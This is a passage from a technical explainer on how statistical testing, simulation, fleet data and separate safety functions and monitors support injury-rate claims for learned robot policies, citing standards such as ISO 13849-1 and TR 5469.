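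A combined failure rate can also hide a good safety result. One of the two accepted policies had a failure rate of 0.81%, but all of its failures were missed goals. It had no safety violations in 10,000 trials, which supports a much lower limit on the violation rate. A team concerned with harm should report that limit separately.

The certificate depends heavily on the safety budget, which has no connection to an injury limit. For one robot under small, bounded noise, the upper limit averaged 3.3% with a budget of 100 and 47.5% with a budget of 25. The method also assumes that trials are independent and have the same failure probability. A simulator can approximate this by resetting everything and drawing new random conditions, but a real robot meets the assumption less easily because it wears, heats up and works in the same room all day.

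For a single setting, far fewer trials may be enough. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail. At 95% confidence, it takes 59 trials with no failures. They suggest adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, but their exact limits assume that the number of trials is fixed in advance. If a team ran 45 trials and extended the test to 77 after one failure, it would accept a policy with a true failure rate of 5% about 14.5% of the time, rather than 10%.

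One accepted policy failed in 2.9% of trials without noise and in 68% of trials with the highest level of random noise in both observations and actions. Its failure rate in use depends on how often each level of noise occurs, so neither figure is that rate.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are inefficient for finding rare dangers. A *targeted search* varies the lighting, object positions or instructions and concentrates on the scenes that bring the policy closest to a violation. The force or distance margin can guide the search even before a violation occurs.

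Such a search can give the team a reproducible example to fix and a condition to exclude or guard against. It can't directly give a failure rate, because it selects scenes for being dangerous. If 40 of 500 searched scenes contain a violation, the 8% depends on the search as much as on the policy, since a more effective search would find more violations in the same policy.

To obtain a rate, the team has to know how common each condition c is in use:

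violation rate = Σ_c P(c) × P(violation given c)

Suppose a glass stands at the edge of the table in 1% of a robot's tasks. The team runs 500 random trials with the glass there and sees 50 violations, so this condition adds 10% × 1% = 0.1% to the overall violation rate. Another 500 random trials under all other conditions produce no violations, but the upper limit on the violation rate there is still nearly 0.6%. The search found the worst known danger, but most of the remaining uncertainty about the overall rate comes from ordinary conditions.

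The same correction works for individual trials. Each violation gets a weight equal to the probability of its scene in use divided by the probability that the test would select that scene. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of trials estimates the violation rate in use. This method, *importance sampling*, can save many trials when both probabilities are known and the test could select every scene in which a violation may occur. However, an adaptive search usually doesn't provide the selection probabilities, and few teams know how often each scene occurs in a customer's kitchen.

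RoboLab trains a neural network to estimate which scene conditions, such as camera position or distance to an object, are most strongly associated with success or failure. The result helps testers choose further tests, but a condition that appears in most failures may also be common in all trials.

A search may find no failures because it is a poor search. A team can check this by planting failures and seeing whether the search finds them, as it would for automated video review. After fixing the failures that a search finds, the team needs a new set of random trials to estimate the failure rate.

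### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulation can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but its results may be wrong in ways that more simulated trials can't reveal. In one case that Abuelsamen cites, a policy succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 on the real arm.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small number of real trials to correct the simulator. The researchers recreate each real trial in simulation and calculate the average difference between the two results. They then run many more simulated trials and add the correction:

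estimate = average of all additional simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the simulator is consistently too optimistic, the second term removes the bias. The uncertainty of that term depends on how closely the paired results agree. With 60 pairs and up to 700 additional simulations, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and by more than 20% when it was 0.59. Abuelsamen notes that this reduction disappears when the correlation is close to zero.

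For rare violations, the number of real trials remains the main constraint. Suppose none of the 60 pairs or 700 additional simulations contains a violation. The simulations suggest that the dangers the simulator includes are rare. But up to 4.9% of real trials could contain a violation that the simulator misses, because 60 real trials without a violation can't rule out a rate that low. Running 70,000 simulations instead of 700 wouldn't change that figure.

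## Converting trial results into harm per hour of operation

A limit on violations per trial doesn't tell a factory how often its workers might get hurt. That also depends on how many trials the robot runs in an hour, how often someone is within its reach, and how many violations would injure that person. Multiplying the four factors gives an injury rate:

injuries per hour = violations per trial × trials per hour × chance that a person is in reach × chance of injury given a violation

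Trials usually provide only the first factor. The other three need separate evidence, and the team often has to guess at them.

### A worked case

Suppose a policy completes 1,000 trials without a violation. By the zero-failure rule, the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.3% per trial at 95% confidence. Suppose also that in the factory, the robot will run 60 trials an hour, a person will be within reach 5% of the time, and one violation in ten would injure that person.

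| Step | Calculation | Upper limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.003 × 60 | 0.18 |
| Violations with a person in reach | 0.18 × 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Injuries | 0.009 × 0.1 | 0.0009 |

This is one injury in about 1,100 hours, or nearly two in a working year of 2,000 hours. The policy may be far safer, but at 60 trials an hour the whole test lasted less than 17 hours, too short to rule out a danger that appears every few weeks.

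The number of trials per hour should come from the real workplace, not a laboratory, where researchers spend much of their time resetting the scene. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a 2026 paper about learned controllers on a live electric-motor production line, distinguishes the robot's nominal cycle time from its effective pace, which includes pauses for safety and material handling.

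A team can find out how often people are within the robot's reach by recording the workspace with an area scanner for several weeks. The recording should include cleaning, jams and shift changes, when people come closest.

The chance of injury is the hardest factor to estimate, and a test with no violations provides no data on it. The team can use violations by earlier versions of the policy, or drive the arm into a measuring device and compare the forces with the limits for each body region. If one of ten such contacts would have caused an injury, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% upper limit is 39%. Using 39% in the worked case raises the result from 0.0009 to about 0.0035 injuries an hour. Multiplying two 95% limits also lowers the guaranteed confidence to 90%, because either limit could be wrong.

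"Injury" also needs a definition, since a bruise and a crushed hand shouldn't count equally. A team can calculate a separate rate for each severity level, using the chance that a violation causes harm at least that serious.

### Violations are not independent of people

Multiplying the factors as above assumes that violations are no more common when someone is nearby. The exact formula replaces the share of time that a person is in reach with the chance that a person is in reach *when a violation occurs*. The two values can differ greatly. A sleeve in front of the camera may cause the error that makes the arm hit the wearer. People also reach in because something has gone wrong, for example to pick up a part the robot has just dropped.

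Suppose a person was in reach in only 50 of the 1,000 test trials. None of the 50 contained a violation, but such a small number can't rule out a violation rate of 5.8% when people are present. The robot runs three trials an hour with a person in reach, so the limit becomes:

3 × 0.058 × 0.1 = 0.017 injuries per hour

This is about 20 times the earlier result from the same test. If the laboratory was empty in all 1,000 trials, the test provides no direct evidence about how the policy behaves around people.

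One remedy is to run all 1,000 trials with a moving mannequin within the robot's reach. If none contains a violation, the limit is again 3 × 0.003 × 0.1 = 0.0009, but the calculation no longer relies on the assumption that people make no difference. The result still depends on how closely the mannequin looks and moves like a worker.

The timing of visits matters too. A person who is within the robot's reach 5% of the time may make one long visit per shift or reach in for three seconds during every one-minute trial. In the second case, the policy has to handle a moving hand 60 times an hour, and the test should reproduce that.

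### Why the result is not a PFHd

The limit of 0.0009 injuries an hour can't be compared directly with the band for PL d, which runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. PFHd, the measure used for that band, counts dangerous failures of a protective function, not injuries. The limit is 900 times the upper end of the band, but this doesn't mean the policy misses PL d by a factor of 900. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from the robot maker Universal Robots, explains that PFHd applies to the entire function, including any external equipment.

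The evidence also differs, since PFHd is based on component data while the 0.0009 figure mainly reflects the length of the test. Another 1,000 clean trials would halve that figure without any change to the robot.

The causes of failure also differ. Unlike wear in a relay, software faults are present from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software failures look random only because the inputs from the surroundings are unpredictable. In a learned policy, an error is part of the behaviour that training produced. If a policy mistakes a grey glove for a cloth, it may do so whenever the glove appears in similar light. Its error rate therefore depends on how many people wear grey gloves, and a second identical computer running the same policy would make the same mistake.

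Car safety standards separate these problems. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as the standard for hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where the system has no faulty component but can't handle the situation. The mistake with the glove would fall under ISO 21448.

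Even a very long test without failures wouldn't give the policy a performance level. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin and Littlewood explain that IEC 61508 assigns an integrity level to a safety function, and the software that carries out the function inherits it. The standard recommends methods for developing the software but doesn't require statistical evidence that it is reliable. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this odd, since the function can't meet its target unless the software meets it too.

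The comparison with PL d still gives a sense of scale. To show with 95% confidence that any failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a team needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years of continuous operation by one robot.

An injury target of 10⁻⁶ an hour could take less testing, because most violations in the worked case injure nobody. If the 5% and 10% are right, the violation rate can be 200 times the injury target. The team would then need 15,000 hours without a violation, or about 900,000 trials. This reduction depends entirely on the 5% and 10%, which the trials didn't measure.

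### Three classic arguments about the limits of testing

Butler and Finelli considered software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, the average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of fixing each fault that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take 340,000 years. The same problem affects a team that retrains a policy after each failure and plots the falling failure rate. The curve can show progress, but extrapolating it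 far below the measured rates is guesswork.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise argued that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. IEC 61508 itself accepts that this is very difficult, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes. A short calculation shows how little a clean record supports claims about much longer periods. If all failure rates seemed equally plausible before the test, the chance of no failure in the next t hours after T clean hours is:

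T / (T + t)

If all rates were equally plausible before the test, then after 17 clean hours the chance of another 17 is only 50%, and the chance of a clean working year of 2,000 hours is less than 1%. That assumption is pessimistic for a carefully built system, but the test itself can't justify a more favourable one.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that automated cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 mph. If deaths occurred at that rate, estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

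Useful tests of robots are still possible despite these results. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour and call the range from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate. A target of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires a lot of testing but may be feasible. Less severe harm is also easier to measure because it is more common. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries, which occurred 77 times per 100 million miles.

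Ashmore (2014) responds to general pessimism about quantifying software reliability in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can do it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows them may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is a good reason to calculate injury rates for learned policies even when the limits are too high to support release, because the calculation shows which factor is worth reducing or measuring better.

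### Using what is known before the test

The zero-failure rule leaves out what the team knew before the first trial. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) includes that knowledge, with as few further assumptions as possible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) starts with one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below our engineering goal ε". Many probability distributions fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

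For a test without failures, the least favourable case is easy to describe. If the system meets its goal, its rate is exactly ε. If it doesn't, its rate is just above the limit p that the team wants to rule out, where it is hardest to detect. With prior confidence θ, the confidence after n clean hours is approximately:

confidence = θ e^(−εn) / [θ e^(−εn) + (1 − θ) e^(−pn)]

Zhao and colleagues applied the method with human drivers' death rate as the benchmark and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. If prior confidence that the cars meet the goal is 90%, reaching 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. If prior confidence is only 10%, it takes 476 million miles.

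The same formula can be applied to a robot with a limit of 10⁻⁶ failures an hour and a goal of 10⁻⁸:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Years for one robot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 755,000 | 86 |
| 50% | about 2.97 million | 340 |
| 10% | about 5.19 million | 593 |
| Not used (zero-failure rule) | about 3 million | 342 |

Under the zero-failure rule, the confidence level caps the chance that a system whose rate is too high will pass, while under the Bayesian method it is the assessor's probability that the rate is below the limit.

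With 95% prior confidence, the robot would need almost no testing, so the safety claim would depend mostly on whether that prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on how often similar systems have proved fault-free. A VLA model has no long record of this kind, and nobody can check its parameters line by line. Most of the case for 90% confidence would therefore have to come from a separate protective system rather than from the policy.

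If the only prior statement concerns the goal ε, the method also cannot support a claim of a rate below ε, however long the system operates without failure. A single failure can substantially increase the amount of operation needed. In one of the paper's examples, supporting a particular limit after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if the assessor starts with all rates equally plausible.

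### Pooling hours from many robots

A thousand robots working around the clock would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. Fleet data is therefore the most practical way to show that a policy meets very low limits, but only if the robots run the same policy under comparable conditions. The pooled result is also an average, so a single site can exceed the limit without changing it much. If one site in a hundred had a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, it would add only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the fleet's average, although its workers would face 50 times the intended limit.

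The calculation also requires the operator to detect every failure, one of the conditions Ladkin and Littlewood list. Workers may not report a light blow or a pinched finger. If the fleet's records capture only half of all failures, a clean record supports a limit twice the one the formula gives.

Records need enough detail to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and four errors, of which two are unnecessary interventions and two are missed dangers. If the log lists only "four errors", the assessor has to guess how many were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that even deliberately cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

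Collecting fleet hours exposes people to the risk before the evidence is complete. *Confidence bootstrapping*, a method by Bishop and colleagues that Salako and Muhammad describe, can limit this exposure by deploying the system in stages. Incident-free operation at each stage supports a prediction about a limited future period. A robot maker might begin with ten robots for a month and add more only if their record supports it. The first stage has no operating record, so other evidence must justify it.

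### Learning from near misses

Events that can lead to injuries are more common than injuries, so a team can measure their rate sooner. Examples are a contact above the force limit, a person inside the protective separation distance, and a stop that an operator triggers to prevent a collision. If a fleet has 200 such events in 100,000 hours and one in 500 would lead to an injury, the estimated injury rate is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At that rate, the fleet would probably have no injuries to count in those 100,000 hours.

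The ratio of one in 500 is the weak point, because it may come from an older robot and a new policy can change it. For example, a policy that has fewer near misses but moves faster may cause more injuries per near miss. Averages can also hide the events that matter most. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge or spike in force may matter more than many normal trials.

Interventions are particularly hard to interpret because when an operator or monitor stops the arm and nobody gets hurt, the outcome doesn't show whether the stop was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. This depends on a model of the robot and the people around it, so it may not settle the question.

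Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on a falling rate of *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver takes over from an automated car, though they consider predictions of that rate useful for planning. On a robot, the number of interventions could fall because the policy has improved or because operators have become less attentive.

### When daily use differs from the test

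The calculations so far assume that the robot will meet the same conditions in use as in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical, not just similar. They describe software whose developers were sure that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Long operation with GPS available could not have revealed this dependence. A robot policy may similarly depend on a window, a table edge or the colour of a work uniform.

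A robot in a kitchen or warehouse can't meet the requirement of identical conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a 2026 dissertation, argues that everyday settings vary and change so much that a deployed policy will eventually make errors, however much data its developers used.

Recent experiments show that small changes to a robot's surroundings can substantially lower its performance. *World Pilot* (2026) trained four policies on tasks such as folding towels and fitting lids, then changed the objects or their positions. The success rate of the paper's own policy fell by up to 20 percentage points, and those of the other three fell by 25 to 50. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tested humanoid robots on household tasks. Moving a table by 30 cm lowered the average task score by 13 points for the paper's new policy and by 30 points for π0.5. In another task, an unfamiliar office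 chair near the robot's path lowered each policy's score by about 27 points.

Some changes to the test conditions don't affect a policy's success rate. In *LaST1.0* (2026), a policy put a bottle of facial cleanser in a bag in 70% of trials. Its success rate stayed at 70% with extra objects on the table, but fell to about 55% with a banana instead of the bottle and to 50% with the object in a new position. A competing policy lost 36% of its original success rate with the extra objects and 64% with the banana.

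All three papers introduce new policies, so their authors had an interest in tests where those policies did well. The samples are also small, with 20 trials per setting in *World Pilot*. But even the new policies usually got worse, a result their authors had the least reason to exaggerate.

These experiments measured success, not harm, but the results of Fan and colleagues allow a rough conversion. They found violations in 58% of failed trials and 22% of successful ones. If those shares stayed the same while success fell from 90% to 60%, the overall violation rate would rise from about 26% to 36%. The shares could also change in a new setting, so a team still has to measure violations there.

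Standardised tests leave out some of this variation on purpose. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) fixes the layout, lighting, hardware and reset procedure of its real-robot tests so that laboratories can compare policies fairly. A team that wants to predict harm in daily use needs some trials in which lighting, objects and people vary as they do at the site.

### Changes during operation

Conditions also change after the robot starts work. Workers who see it behave well may stand closer or reach in without waiting. If the share of time with a person in reach rises from 5% to 15%, the injury limit triples with no change in the policy. Brandt also warns that frequent unnecessary stops annoy workers and may tempt them to bypass the safety function. Exposure measured in the first week may therefore be too low for the sixth month, so the team should measure it again.

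Wear has the same consequence for the first factor, the violation rate, which may rise over time as gripper pads become smooth, cables loosen and cameras shift. A 17-hour test can't reveal a problem that develops after 500 hours. Running the trials on a robot with worn parts, as well as on a new one, would give some evidence about the effect of wear.

Separate trials can also miss problems that build up over minutes. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a continuous test in which a robot repeats its task, typically for an hour. Researchers reset the scene only when necessary, so the run includes the effects of earlier mistakes. They count an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. If they also record violations, they can calculate violations per hour without estimating the number of trials per hour.

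A system with memory can change even if its policy's parameters stay fixed. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) tested one such system in simulation. The system succeeded in 61% of trials during a deployment of 100 trials per task, but in only 6% of a later set of trials. The later trials started with the memory saved after trial 100, when the system was already performing poorly, so the drop is evidence of deterioration during use, not just of harder test scenes. Teams that test such systems should record the state of the memory along with the version of the policy.

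### How much evidence survives retraining

Resetting the count of clean trials after retraining can seem wasteful when the change is small. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of either keeping all old evidence or discarding it, and uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to give it partial weight.

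In one example, a self-driving car has operated without failure in winter and will now operate in summer. Difficult scenarios are less common in summer (9% instead of 14%), and the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe then. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 failure-free summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether the car will be as safe in summer.

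The car's software stays the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates for future work. Zhao and colleagues did consider a new software version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The additional miles needed for the new version depend on the assessor's confidence that it is no worse:

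| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did because its calculation starts from a weaker assumption, that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. The calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it met a very ambitious goal.

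Even 80% may be hard to justify for a retrained robot policy, because training on a new task can change how the policy performs old ones. Gao and colleagues say that new parameters need validation before release. The team should calculate the injury limit from the new version's trials alone unless it has strong evidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

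## Relying on a separate safety function

Retraining a policy invalidates earlier evidence about it, but not evidence about a protective stop that works independently of it. The usual industrial approach makes use of this by treating the learned policy as untrusted. The policy may command any movement, and a separate safety function with its own sensors, logic and power switch keeps speed, force or distance within limits. Engineers can calculate a PFHd for such a function, but it protects people only from hazards it can detect, so the safety claim still depends partly on the policy.

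### One command from policy to motor

Suppose a VLA model controls an arm that could trap someone's chest against a wall, and the speed limit is 0.28 m/s, as in the worked case. The model outputs an action that would move the robot's hand 5 cm in 0.1 seconds, or 0.5 m/s.

A software limiter on the robot's computer scales this down to 0.15 m/s. The motion controller converts the result into joint movements, and the drives send current to the motors. The limiter keeps the arm working at a permitted speed. However, it is ordinary software on an ordinary computer and has no performance level, so the safety claim can't depend on it.

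A rated speed monitor runs alongside this path and does not receive the model's action. It calculates the hand's actual speed from the joint sensors and cuts power to the motors if the speed is too high. If the limiter crashes and lets the 0.5 m/s command through, the monitor stops the arm.

The monitor has to trip below 0.28 m/s because the arm can keep accelerating while the monitor reacts. If the arm accelerates at 2 m/s² and the reaction takes 0.05 seconds, the arm gains 0.1 m/s, so the monitor must trip at 0.18 m/s. The limiter holds the arm to 0.15 m/s, slightly below the trip speed, which keeps the monitor from constantly stopping the arm.

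In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues quote the PFHd of each part of a similar chain, an emergency stop built from components made by their employer, Siemens. They give figures under both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machine control systems.

| Part of the chain | What it does | PFHd, ISO 13849-1 | PFHd, IEC 62061 |
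|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Registers that someone has pressed the button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller decides to stop | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors (heavy-duty switches) cut the power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ISO total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours, and both totals fall in the highest grade in machinery standards, PL e or SIL 3. The two standards' values for the same pair of contactors differ by a factor of five, which shows that PFHd depends on the conventions used to calculate it.

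The calculation also depends on how often the policy triggers a stop, because contactors wear out by switching. If they switch twice as often, their expected time to a dangerous failure halves. A policy that triggers a stop a hundred times a day can therefore make the safety function less reliable than calculated, unless the designer allowed for that many stops.

### Which part of the claim rests on what

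A claim that the arm will not injure anyone has three parts, each with its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The arm will not stay above the set speed | PFHd of the monitor and its measured reaction time |
| Contact at that speed will not injure | Force limit, effective mass and contact measurements |
| The arm will not cause harm in some other way | Trials of the policy |

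The limit of 0.0009 injuries an hour from the 1,000 clean trials shows how much the last part can matter. Suppose a PL d monitor covers nine tenths of the violations that could injure someone. The covered violations can cause an injury only after the monitor fails, which happens less than once in a million hours. If the team repairs a failed monitor after the first incident, these violations contribute less than 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, however bad the policy is.

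The other tenth still has a limit of 0.00009 injuries an hour, which is 90 times as high. Upgrading the monitor from PL d to PL e would barely change the total. The team would do better to add a safeguard for the uncovered hazards or to test the policy specifically on those hazards.

### Three uses of AI in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The main published guidance on combining AI with safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually cite as TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it offers information rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the same text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. It covers three uses of AI:

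- inside a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people and triggers the stop
- in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, such as a VLA model behind a rated speed monitor
- as a tool for developing a safety function, such as a program that drafts code for the safety controller

An example scheme in TR 5469 divides these uses into six usage levels. The robot examples below are illustrations.

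| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that reports scanner faults to a technician |
| B1 | Development tool for a function with automated decisions | AI-drafted code for the stop logic |
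| B2 | Development tool for a function without automated decisions | AI-drafted code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A policy whose errors cause extra stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A policy isolated from the stop in every relevant way |

The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report came out. According to TR 5469, a deep learning model is likely to be in Class II or III.

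The boundary between levels C and D matters for a VLA model because the two levels have different requirements. At level D, the risk reduction measures in existing standards are enough for any class of AI, even a model that keeps learning in operation. At level C, there is no accepted route for a Class III model, and learning has to end before use. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, which a robot policy does whenever it causes a stop. A team that wants to argue for level D should therefore show that the stop keeps its PFHd at the highest stop rate the policy could cause. Locking the robot after a fixed number of stops in a shift can cap that rate.

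*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme outside robotics. Its AI system gives human operators predictions of how leaking hydrogen will spread, while an independent emergency shutdown runs on conventional safety logic. The paper assigns the AI to level D because the shutdown works without it.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a three-part technical specification, is due to follow TR 5469. Part 1 will set requirements, Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project page for Part 1, lists the same three uses and specifies that the document is to accompany existing functional safety standards, so it won't replace ISO 13849-1. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 describes a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees.

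TS 22440 was still in draft when last reported. The project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, lists 11 April 2026 as the date when voting and comments on the committee draft closed. The hydrogen paper, from October 2026, still cites TS 22440 as a committee draft. For now, a supplier can't claim conformity with a published TS 22440, and a claim to "meet" TR 5469 means little because that document sets no requirements.

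### AEGIS: a filter that changes unsafe actions

Robot-learning researchers also build protective layers, and some of their papers claim guarantees. These layers can prevent collisions that a speed monitor would allow, but they usually have no PFHd, no certified reaction time and no hardware that detects its own faults. Kim and colleagues recommend separating formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence when judging such work.

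Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, offer a formal guarantee for AEGIS, a filter between a VLA model and the robot. A vision-language model first reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software fits an ellipsoid around the points and another around the robot's hand. It then tracks the distance h between them with a *control barrier function*, a rule that limits how fast the system may approach the edge of its safe region:

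dh/dt ≥ −10 h

With h in metres, the hand may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 5 cm away, at up to 0.1 m/s from 1 cm away, and not at all at zero distance. At each step, AEGIS uses the permitted action closest to the model's original one. This takes about 0.36 milliseconds, so it hardly slows the robot's control loop.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. They ran each of 16 tasks with the obstacle near the target and with it directly in the robot's path, using 50 arrangements for each placement, for a total of 1,600 simulated trials per policy. In half of the comparison, the hand could move but not rotate.

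| Policy | Trials without a collision (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no rotation | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, no rotation | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| π0.5, full movement | 17.1 | 57.8 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, full movement | 68.9 | 67.5 |

This is a large improvement, and the success rate also rose because the robot no longer knocked obstacles over in front of its target. But with full movement, 31% of trials still included a collision despite the mathematical guarantee. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the obstacle and the hand. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors that broke these assumptions, such as choosing the wrong object or discarding too many of the obstacle's surface points. The filter also protects only the hand, so the forearm can still hit obstacles.

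Results for individual tasks vary widely around the average. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists AEGIS results for eight scenes from one group of tasks, in which the share of trials without a collision ranges from 32% to 100%. The eight figures average 74.8%, the same value that Hu and colleagues report for this group without rotation, so they appear to be the original results rather than an independent replication.

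*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) presents a later filter that covers the whole arm, including the previously unprotected forearm, and any object the arm holds. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of trials without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The team also ran it on a real Franka arm while people and obstacles moved through the scene. With the filter, 8.8% of simulated trials still included a collision, so it is far less reliable than a rated stop.

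None of the SafeLIBERO figures measures contact with a person. Hu and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real arm, but they show the results in a video and give no collision rates. They don't count how often AEGIS altered a harmless action, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

A monitor needs a threshold for what counts as unusual. *Conformal calibration* uses past data to set a threshold that limits false alarms, without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

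The team records n normal trials and gives each a score for how unusual it was, such as its highest joint speed. It chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate α, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at this position, rounded up:

position = (1 − α) × (n + 1)

With 99 trials and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new normal trial comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. With fewer than 19 trials, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no threshold can give this guarantee.

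The conformal guarantee limits how often the monitor raises an alarm on normal trials, but not how often it misses dangerous ones. The calibrated threshold describes past behaviour and has no link to injury, so if the recorded trials were all too fast for work near people, the threshold would allow speeds that are too fast as well.

The assumption that new trials resemble the old ones, known as *exchangeability*, is also easy to violate, because a new gripper, a moved camera or a retrained policy can change the scores. The 5% is also an average, so the same monitor might raise false alarms in 1% of trials by day and 20% in the evening, when shadows make the robot hesitate.

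### SafeContract: a monitor with calibrated alarms

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) used this method in SafeContract, which checks a policy's actions without access to the model. SafeContract compares each joint's position and speed with set limits, reduces commands that exceed them and logs each violation. At α = 5%, the calibrated position limits covered 97.9% of the held-out demonstration data. If that is the percentage of individual actions, a 300-step demonstration would still set off about six alarms.

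Gupta calibrates on human demonstrations and then monitors a policy. The guarantee applies only to further demonstrations by the same people, and a policy may move differently even when it does nothing wrong. Calibrating on clean trials of the policy itself would be more appropriate.

The speed limits don't have the conformal guarantee. SafeContract sets each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of the changes between successive actions, so on a robot with 14 joints, up to 14% of ordinary steps could exceed at least one limit. In the block-pushing tests, Gupta used limits of 0 to 512 pixels for position and 30 pixels per step for speed. These round values look hand-set.

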